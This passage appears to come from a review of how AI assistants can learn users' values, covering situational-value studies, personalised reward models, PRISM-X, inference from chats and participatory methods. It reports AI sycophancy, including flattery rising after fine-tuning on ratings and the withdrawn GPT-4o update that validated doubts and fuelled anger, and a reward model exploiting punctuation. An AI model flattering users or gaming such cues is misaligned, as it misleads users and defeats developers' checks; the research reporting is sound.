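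A list of this kind would help a developer decide what to ask users about medicines. But it only describes which values people in general bring up on a subject, so an assistant would still have to learn how much each one matters to a particular user. Some of the new values may also be general values made more specific to the subject. In a debate about lockdowns, for example, "mental health" could be the form that personal security takes. If so, the two kinds of list are compatible, and a developer could use the specific values to ask questions and the general ones to connect the answers across subjects.

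### One person in several relationships

Comparing one person across several settings shows variation within a person more directly. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) did this with private messages. Eighteen people, with a median age of 19.5, contributed 79 chat logs from services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Each log recorded chats with one person or group, such as a parent, a boss or a circle of friends.

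Their system splits a log into separate conversations wherever the messages stop for more than two hours. A language model then rates how strongly the person expresses each of Schwartz's ten original values in each conversation, from 1 to 5, or records that there is no evidence. It also gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how revealing the conversation is overall (insight) and one for how clearly it shows the value in question (confidence). The profile for a relationship is the weighted average of the ratings, where each rating has the weight

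(0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100

When confidence is equal, a conversation with the highest insight score counts five times as much as one with the lowest. A long argument about whether to leave a job therefore affects the profile far more than a message about when to meet.

To test whether the profiles really differed, the researchers built them from 70% of each person's conversations, then matched each remaining conversation to the relationship with the most similar profile. Most matches were wrong, but 36.8% were correct, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Accuracy was above chance for 16 of the 18 people.

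The participants' own impressions somewhat supported the profiles. Before seeing any results, they answered questions about whether they showed a certain value more in one relationship than in another. Their definite answers agreed with the system 71% of the time. The researchers had chosen the questions from the largest differences the system found for each person, so agreement on smaller differences would probably be lower.

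The differences could come from the subject of a chat as much as from the person. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where there was little else to talk about. Another led one student project and was an ordinary member of a second. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, and he attributed this to what each role required.

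Koo and colleagues call their results "demonstrated values", meaning the values that someone expresses in a particular relationship, and do not present them as estimates of what the person actually values. One participant said he cared about achievement far more than his chats suggested. Others discussed anything important by phone or in person. The language model also sometimes took jokes literally. A woman who defers to her mother in messages but argues with her colleagues may value independence equally in both cases and have more reason to avoid conflict with her mother.

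The same value can also take different forms. One participant found that her security score reflected how cautiously she asked for permission in one working relationship and her concern about data privacy in another. An assistant that didn't distinguish between them might make her emails more timid when she wanted software that kept her data secure.

This limits what a developer can safely infer from a separate profile for each context. If a user sounds deferential in emails to her boss, the assistant has good reason to draft the next one in the same tone, but much less reason to conclude that she wants it to make decisions for her at work.

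### Whether anything carries over

The hardest objection to the situational view is that it seems to make learning a user's values pointless. If every context has its own values, an assistant that has helped the student with essays for a year can't use that experience to predict what she wants when she asks about medicines. It is also unclear where one context ends and the next begins. Questions about painkillers and diet might belong to the same context or to different ones. If they are different, the assistant will keep encountering new contexts for as long as she uses it.

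One reply is that a value's importance can change from one context to another while people keep much the same order relative to each other. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) asked 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations of Israel and Germany to rate the same 12 items, covering four values, as family members, as students and as citizens of their country. Earlier work by the same group had found that achievement matters more to adolescents as students, and conformity and benevolence more as family members. In the 2012 study, though, adolescents who valued something more than their peers did in one context tended to do so in the others, with correlations between contexts averaging 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany.

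With a correlation of 0.42, someone in the upper half on a value at home has about a 64% chance of being in the upper half at school. The true correlation may well be higher, because scores based on three items contain a lot of error. The standard correction, dividing by the average reliability of 0.65, raises the two correlations to about 0.65 and 0.80. However, the adolescents rated identical items for each context in the same questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to answer consistently.

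An assistant can combine this stability with what it knows about the task. Suppose that users rate independence at 4.0 on average for essays and 3.0 for medical questions, and that the student gives it 5.0 for essays. If her scores in the two contexts correlate at 0.5 and ratings are equally spread out in both, the best estimate for medical questions is

3.0 + 0.5 × (5.0 − 4.0) = 3.5

In medical matters, the assistant should expect her to want less independence than she wants with essays, but more than most people want. It can learn the averages from other users, so it can make this kind of estimate even when a context is new to her. Consistent with this approach, Strack and Gennerich, in *Personal and situational values predict ethical reasoning*, tested 132 Germans in seven situations and found that personal and situational values both helped to predict which ethical arguments people accepted.

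Contexts may also be fewer and broader than the objection assumes. In their second study, Seligman and colleagues asked people with experience of allocating water to rank 16 ethical considerations for five current disputes in Australia. The rankings were similar in all five. People who know a field may apply much the same priorities throughout it. If so, an assistant could learn a user's values for medical questions as a whole without starting again for each drug.

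However, values don't always carry over between contexts, and the relationship can even reverse. Daniel and colleagues also studied adolescents from immigrant families. In Germany, those who valued self-direction or conformity more as members of their ethnic group tended to value it less in other contexts. If an assistant carried such a user's score over between these contexts, its estimate would be worse than if it had assumed she was average.

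## The case for learning from what people choose while using an assistant

If priorities shift between tasks, what someone picks during a task is the most direct evidence of what she wants from it. An assistant could show the student two answers to her medication question, one that urges her to see a doctor and one that lists her options, and learn from the one she prefers. Her choice reflects the situation, so nobody has to work out how her priorities for essays apply to medicines. It also reflects her value weights and her grounding, including how she thinks a list of medicines would affect her safety.

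People can also choose well without being able to explain their choices. A user might never think to write in a questionnaire that she hates warnings buried under reassurance, but she will keep rejecting answers that bury them.

A single choice doesn't show why the user made it, as we saw with the two users who had the same medication question. Supporters of this approach can accept that when the assistant is predicting preferences for similar requests. If the student wanted to be sent to a doctor about painkillers, she will probably want the same for sleeping tablets, whether the cause is her weights or her scores. The ambiguity only does harm when the assistant predicts what she wants for unrelated requests. The case also depends on how well stated priorities predict users' choices, which Chen and colleagues tested with PRISM's ratings.

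### From choices to a reward model

Developers usually learn from choices by training a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number for how much people will like it. The standard formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use it in this form, where r is an answer's reward:

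P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model gives the doctor's visit a reward of 1.65 and the list 1.10. The gap is 0.55, so the model predicts that a user will prefer the doctor's visit 63% of the time. With no gap the prediction would be 50%, and with a gap of 2 it would be 88%. Adding ten to both rewards would not change the prediction, because the gap would stay the same.

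Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made more probable, and surprising choices change the rewards more. If a user picks the doctor's visit, the gap between the two rewards widens in proportion to 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, and if she picks the list, it narrows in proportion to 0.63. Over many choices, the gap settles where the predicted share of each choice matches the actual share. The developer can then train the assistant to write answers that earn high rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

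A pooled reward model gives an answer the same reward for every user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes two users, one who prefers a formal answer to a question and one who prefers a casual answer. The pooled model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither. An uneven split is worse for the minority. If 63% of users want to be told to see a doctor, an assistant that maximises the pooled reward will also say this to the 37% who don't.

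### Adding a term for each user

Shenfeld and colleagues personalize the reward by making it a weighted sum, much like the formula for a value system. Each answer is scored on several "base functions", which are the same for everyone, and each user has her own weights for them. Unlike value weights, these weights can be negative. A program learns the base functions from the choices of many users, so nobody names them beforehand.

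Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal adjustment. Suppose there are two base functions, which happen to track how directive an answer is and how detailed it is:

| | Directive | Detailed | Reward, shared weights | Reward, one user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
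| Urge a doctor's visit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| List the options | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Shared weight | 1.5 | 1.0 | | |
| One user's weight | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |

The shared weights produce the rewards in the earlier example. The user in the last column is the man who has managed his condition for ten years. His personal adjustments, −1.0 for directive answers and +0.5 for detailed ones, lower the predicted chance that he prefers the doctor's visit from 63% to 40%.

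Once the base functions are fixed, learning about a new user means estimating only a handful of weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that a few dozen ranked pairs are enough.

However, we can't read a user's values from these weights. Shenfeld's and Eldagla's teams both point out that mixing the base functions and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The labels in the table are therefore there for convenience, and a real user would see only a row of numbers with no agreed meaning.

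### Four models compared blind

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users. PRISM-X tested it on the people whose choices had trained the models. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues had 530 returning PRISM participants, from 52 countries, compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.
- The pooled model was the same model after further training, or fine-tuning, on all the PRISM ratings together.
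- The personalised model used the same ratings but also learned ten strings of numbers for each participant, which the software placed before the participant's message like invisible words.
- The prompted model had no training on the ratings. It received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or also on a summary of the participant's earlier conversations and preferences. Half the participants got a larger version of Llama for this condition.

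The fine-tuning applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, treating an answer's reward as the amount by which training had made that answer more likely, so it needed no separate reward model.

Participants completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent one opening message to all four models and chose their favourite reply. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100.

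| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Choices from 2023 were still improving answers two years later, even on emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. That is good evidence that application data can stay useful and carry over to a new subject. But about three quarters of the gain came from pooled data on what people in general had preferred. Individual data added a statistically significant 1.46 points on the 100-point scale, though the final rankings showed no clear difference between the fine-tuned personalised and pooled models. When asked about a hypothetical weekly subscription, participants offered $0.43 more for the personalised model than for the base model, and $0.33 more for the pooled model.

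The pooled model may already have been partly personalized. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model can learn what suits the kind of person who asks a given question without knowing who is asking.

Participants' stated preferences were also stable. 92% agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 for an ideal AI model still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own words is easy, but participants could also edit the text, and the 47% who did mostly made small changes. This stability supports asking people what they want as much as it supports learning from their choices. The prompted model's poor result doesn't count strongly against asking, because much of its disadvantage came from its shorter replies, and larger commercial models may make better use of a written profile.

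### What the ratings rewarded

The fine-tuned models' first replies were 71 characters longer on average than those of the other two, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. The original PRISM study used a 50-word limit to try to prevent this. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, but the personalised model kept a significant lead over the base model on every main measure. Training on individual data therefore seems to do more than make replies longer.

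The researchers also had a language model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the other two and shows how much higher a participant's rating tended to be for each extra point on a trait, holding length constant.

| Trait | Change after fine-tuning | Rating points per point of trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 |
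| Flattery and excessive agreement | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences | +0.63 | 1.11 |

If these associations were causal, the extra specificity would raise ratings by about 2.2 points, the extra flattery by 1.1 and the extra relationship-seeking by 0.7. Most of the total comes from specificity, which users have good reason to want. But the models also became more flattering because people had rewarded traits that go with flattery, and two years later people rewarded flattery again. Many participants had asked for truthfulness, and some of them were presumably training the models away from it. Whether a choice made in the moment should override that instruction is a question about authority, which can't be settled with ratings.

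Flattery also grew within conversations. When a user became more agreeable, the model tended to become more flattering in the next turn, and when the model became more flattering, the user tended to become more agreeable. A rating at the end of such a conversation partly reflects a mood the model helped create.

### Inferring values from conversations

Most users rarely rate anything, so developers also look for information in what users do while using the assistant. Simple signals are not very informative. In PRISM-X, the model that a participant spoke to first, or wrote the most to, matched the one they explicitly preferred only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

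Users also like this kind of inference less than being asked directly. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate methods of learning their preferences on usefulness, comfort and control. Active methods, in which people state preferences or rate answers, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which infer preferences from other information, averaged 52.5. Chat history scored in between, because people thought it was useful but felt it gave them less control.

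Conversations contain much more information than clicks. If a user says she turned down a better-paid job to stay near her parents, a language model can infer something about her values even though she never mentioned them. Yun and colleagues tested this kind of inference by comparing a month of chats with the 57-item questionnaire. Their chatbot, Day, acted as a curious friend, and its instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it 159 messages on average.

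The language model's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at about 0.58. On individual questions, the model matched the participant's exact answer 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because a model can do fairly well by knowing what most people value. For independent thought, the estimates were within one point 75% of the time, but they scored only 0.01 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly everyone rates independent thought highly, so the model could be close for each person without telling them apart. Agreement was better for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), middling for freedom of action (0.32) and personal safety (0.31), and poor for the safety of society (0.08). So for the student's two values, a month of chat would give an assistant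 weak evidence of how she differs from other people.

Some errors came from what people hadn't talked about. One participant never mentioned national security, and the model rated his concern for a safe and stable country at 2 out of 6, but he had rated it 5. Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. The model inferred from one man's remark about a cheap kebab that he didn't care about wealth. Several participants said that a month was too short or that they had shown the chatbot only one side of themselves.

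When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% preferred the one from their own questionnaire. Chance and flattery can't explain all of the other 25%, since some had misread survey questions that the model had interpreted correctly. But others may have been too easily persuaded. The man whose concern for national security the model had missed began to think the model was right after he read its explanation.

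The chats did better in a more practical test. A language model answered questions in each participant's voice, once using the chats and once using only the survey scores. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them. On personal questions they had written themselves, the chat version averaged 4.83 and the survey version 4.62. On a question about wealth, the averages were 4.80 and 4.85. The chats gave the model concrete details, such as a fear of heights, that no values survey would contain. But participants judged tone along with content, so part of the score reflects how well the model copied their writing style.

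Ordinary use of an assistant may reveal less about people's values than chats with a friendly bot. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that called for judgement rather than plain facts. The values Claude expressed varied strongly with the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" was prominent in relationship advice. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded only the values that users stated explicitly, and they found none in 55% of conversations.

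The most common user values were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which were also unusually steady across tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the situational view, because the data are anonymous and don't follow individuals from one task to another. The values are also often standards for a piece of work. "Authenticity" came up most in marketing copy, fiction and job applications, where it probably describes how a text should sound more often than how its author wants to live.

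### Learning the style instead of the value

Choices can mislead an assistant when a value and a surface feature occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and who all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that mistakes the specialty for the patient's reason will recommend family doctors who don't explain things well, instead of any doctor who does.

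To test whether language models learn a user's values or surface features of the options, the researchers invented users whose choices always combined one value with one surface feature. A user might consistently choose options that avoid harm and use formal language over options that promote justice and use informal language. After seeing 5 to 40 such examples, the model had to predict the user's choice between two new options with the pairing reversed, one that avoided harm in informal language and one that promoted justice in formal language. Its prediction showed whether it was following the value or the style.

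Across nine models, the predictions followed the value an average of only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. No model reached 50%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Telling the models to look for the underlying value raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning.

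The examples fit a user who cares about formal language just as well as one who cares about avoiding harm, so the models weren't exactly wrong. In real life the two would rarely coincide every time, and the researchers describe their design as a worst case. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 that learned from examples in a prompt, without any training on the task, so newer or specially trained models may do better. Still, the consistent lean towards style is a problem, because a developer would rather an assistant treated the two explanations as equally likely, or asked the user.

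The models did much better when the researchers labelled each option with the value it served. This suggests the models could recognise a value in an option but had difficulty inferring it from a pattern of choices. If so, a few words from the user about why she prefers an answer could help an assistant more than another 20 choices.

Reward models trained on real choices can also pick up irrelevant features. Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code put brackets and quotation marks around rejected answers but not chosen ones, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation, and did so with about 98% accuracy. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. High accuracy at predicting choices is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about values.

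### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

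OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback contributed to sycophancy in an April update to ChatGPT. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down often indicates a real fault, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

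The thumbs data may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI put more of the blame on too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding thumbs data, though it is consistent with what PRISM-X later measured in a controlled comparison.

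The failure of the checks is more informative. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and got good results from their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had used people's choices to help shape the model, then relied on more choices of the same kind to approve it. If people tend to reward flattery, collecting more of their ratings won't reveal the problem. A developer needs some other evidence, and OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to give expert judgement more weight.

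### Better questions and longer histories

Defenders of this approach can reply that most of these failures come from learning from whatever choices people happen to make. An assistant could instead select which comparisons to show the user. Shenfeld and colleagues find the sets of weights that fit a user's choices so far, then ask the user to choose between the two responses for which those sets' predictions differ most.

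The student's preferences for suggested edits and for the doctor's visit placed her autonomy weight between 0.143 and 0.636. Another question like those two might not narrow that range at all, but a pair of answers that are equally good at a weight of 0.39 would halve it, whichever she chose. Four questions chosen this way would reduce the range from about 0.49 to 0.03, if she answered consistently and the scores were right. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

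They also tried the method on 28 volunteers. After 15 choices from each person, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This is encouraging, but because the comparison was only with the default, some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like. Comparing each volunteer's personalised answers with answers tailored to a different volunteer would have shown how much.

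The results from simulated users deserve less weight. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each of their participants. Even when given the participant's real conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

By choosing its questions, the assistant could also separate a user's preferences about style from her values. If the student always prefers formal answers that send her to a doctor, the assistant can ask her to choose between an informal answer that sends her to one and a formal answer that doesn't. But a program that picks questions from its own base functions will only do this if those functions already represent style and value separately. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which values and features to test, which is the same problem that survey designers face.

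A second reply is that the studies had too little data on each person, since PRISM participants normally held only six conversations. Eldagla and colleagues studied 200 users with longer histories in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. These users had made a median of 225 comparisons. Removing all personal adjustments from the model changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The adjustments helped no more for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, adjustments based on five comparisons made predictions about one percentage point worse than the shared weights alone.

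The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. When simulated users had sharply different tastes, a user's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's real answers, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed preferences that are weaker or that the model can't represent, and the small gain in PRISM-X suggests that some exist.

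The shared weights, however, predicted people's choices equally well whether or not those people had contributed to them. On this evidence, an assistant should start a new user with what most people prefer and depart from it only when her own choices clearly call for it. On the first day, the student's assistant would urge her to see a doctor because most users want that, and it would need more than a handful of her choices before it changed its approach.

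## The case for working values out together with users

Researchers who favour joint work with users doubt an assumption behind both surveys and records of people's choices, that users already have a view for the assistant to find. If the student has never thought about how hard an assistant should press her to see a doctor, her first answer is little more than a guess. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) argue in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* that people often can't say in advance which behaviour fits a value such as respect. If they are right, the assistant should take a user through some cases to help her form a view, as well as record the one she starts with.

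The idea comes from design research. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s, when researchers involved workers in planning their own jobs and workplaces. Starting in the 1990s, Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design, in which designers should consider, from the start of a project, the values of everyone a system affects. Friedman's group defines values broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Zhu and colleagues later adapted the approach to algorithms. But Lee, Kusbit and colleagues point out in *WeBuildAI* (2019) that designers who follow the process from Zhu's group still interpret what people say and make the trade-offs themselves. Three procedures from 2019 and 2024 let participants do more of this work.

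### Refining one value in conversation

Blair and colleagues built a system that helps someone turn a vague value into a personal reward model. In their first study, 21 people at their university used it to define respect in a simple computer game. Four agents each own an orchard in one quarter of a small grid, and they earn rewards for picking apples. The participant decides whether one of them is treating its neighbours with respect. The conversation has five steps:

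1. Software sorts over 1,000 recorded episodes into groups of similar ones and picks a typical episode from each group, so that the participant sees varied behaviour.
2. For each of these episodes, the participant says in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses what the participant is paying attention to, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. The participant corrects the guess and can judge the first episodes again.
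4. The model predicts the participant's verdict on new episodes, and the software asks about the one where the model is least certain.
5. The model then acts as the reward model. With the participant's explanations in its prompt, it gives an episode 1 if the behaviour fits that person's idea of respect and 0 if it doesn't.

The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Participants judged respect by 12 different features, and only two people used exactly the same set. One looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. They were all judging the same value but grounded it in different features, which a survey question about the importance of respect would have missed.

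Participants then labelled 50 more episodes, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the reward models. In a second study, nine people went through the same process for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case. The table shows how often four methods predicted a person's labels. The figures for respect are adjusted so that guessing scores 50%.

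| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the whole conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with the first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

For respect, the pooled network did no better than guessing even with 630 labels, because people disagreed too much about what respect meant. The conversation did better with only a handful of episodes per person. In the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, both networks did better than the conversation. Conversation therefore seems most useful when people disagree about what a value means and each can give only a few examples.

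The first two rows suggest that reflection helps, but they don't isolate its effect, because the whole conversation included the extra question in step 4 as well as the reflection in step 3. Participants also labelled the test episodes after the conversation, so if someone had adopted one of the system's suggestions, the version that had recorded this would predict their labels better. The gain shows that the system captured what people thought by the end, but it can't show that their final view was better than their first.

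### Writing rules and testing them on cases

People can also refine a view by stating it as a rule and checking whether they agree with the results. Lee and colleagues tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that takes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff wanted an algorithm to suggest who should receive each donation. They had to balance equity (sending food where the need was greatest) against efficiency (shorter drives for volunteers). The researchers recruited 23 staff members, donors, recipients and volunteers, and 15 completed every session over a year.

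In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. The descriptions used eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Software then fitted a weight to each factor, much as in the weighted sum for a value system. In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their learned models. In the third session, the researchers showed each participant graphs of both models without saying which was which. They also showed every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then picked the model that better represented their thinking.

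Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 people with complete data, the learned model matched an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new comparisons, and the rules matched 78%. The learned model had an advantage because many participants had updated it last, after they had clarified their views by writing rules. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rules even though they matched 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

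Alternating between cases and rules helped some people notice their inconsistencies. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. When he wrote his rules, he decided that size shouldn't matter, and he used the next set of comparisons to check whether he could stick to that.

The format of the questions also affected what people cared about. The comparisons made one staff member think of everyday problems such as travel time, but when she wrote rules she gave more weight to poverty and income. She chose the learned model because she decided travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Using both formats let her see both answers and choose between them herself, whereas a survey with only one format would have recorded one answer and missed the other.

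Each individual model then voted on every donation by ranking the possible recipients, which earned more points the higher they ranked. Participants agreed that some groups should have more influence, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread the food more evenly than the staff had. An inequality index, where 0 means equal shares and 100 means one recipient gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median trip was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. But a simulation can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

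### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people to compare the values themselves. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third from someone asking about the weapons used in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

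A chatbot then interviewed the participant about what an assistant should consider when it answers. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what they paid attention to in their own choices, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. The chatbot was meant to keep only the criteria that matter for their own sake. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, the opening hours are only a practical concern, but a room quiet enough for an intimate talk reflects something they value.

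The result is a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Honesty can produce several cards, such as one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence and another about noticing how other people could misread one's words. The cards could separate PRISM participants who all asked for "truthfulness" but meant different things by it. In the trial, 97% of people produced a card.

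Next, a language model wrote stories in which someone stops acting on one value and starts acting on another. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other there. For example, the new value might make clear what was really important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. Whenever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one. These links form the "moral graph".

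To find the leading values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, a method originally designed for ranking web pages. A value's score depends on how many values it improves on and on how highly those values score themselves. Suppose people make these judgements about the medication question:

| Value | Judged wiser than | Links received | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every option | None | 0 | 0.13 |
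| Send her to a doctor | None | 0 | 0.13 |
| Help her understand the risks | Both of the above | 2 | 0.34 |
| Help her decide with someone who knows her history | Help her understand the risks | 1 | 0.41 |

The value of helping her understand the risks receives the most links, but the last value scores highest because it improves on the strongest of the others. The scores use PageRank's usual settings.

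In the trial, women who had considered an abortion most often named a value called "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method brings out the views of people with relevant experience, though one value on one question is weak evidence.

The trial produced 85 values and 100 links, and the median participant took 15 minutes. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair place. Participants were as likely to endorse cards written for other questions as cards written for their own, at about 38% in both cases. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But the software selected cards similar to the participant's own, which made the test easier to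 pass.

### The influence of whoever asks the questions

Critics could object that these procedures create the views they are meant to discover. Several participants in the respect study said the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The stories about wisdom carry a greater risk, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing people an equally convincing story about the reverse change. If people approved of that change too, their answers would show only that the stories were persuasive.

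Defenders can reply that no way of asking is neutral, since even a survey's instructions affect the answers. In a conversation, the user can at least see a suggestion and reject it. One participant in the respect study kept the original definition after considering the alternatives. The food-rescue sessions reduced the problem further by showing people their own earlier answers instead of a language model's ideas, although the researchers still chose the eight factors.

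The reply is reasonable for a research study but less so for a commercial assistant that interviews its own users, because its developer may prefer some answers to others. The developer could randomly vary the suggestions users see and measure how much the suggestions affect their final views.

### Public input on how assistants behave

AI companies have also consulted the public about rules for all their users. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans helped the company and the Collective Intelligence Project write a constitution, a set of principles for training a language model. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept only the statements with enough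 support in both.

About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small test model on each constitution. People who talked to the models found them equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

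The organisers disclosed how much they had decided themselves. They invited only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in pilot runs. They also removed statements they considered irrelevant or unworkable, merged similar ones and reworded the rest for training. Klingefjord and colleagues compared their own moral graph trial with two similar Polis exercises they ran, and the moral graph participants gave more favourable answers on whether the process represented them and deserved their trust.

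In their paper on the Anthropic exercise, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones to decide how a model behaves. But such an exercise doesn't bind the company that runs it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's current intentions for its assistant and acknowledges feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that this constitution makes no reference to the public exercise, and that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

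OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which guides how it trains and evaluates its models (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

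A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others.

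This was closer to a survey than to joint work. Participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, and nobody asked them whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists both as limitations.

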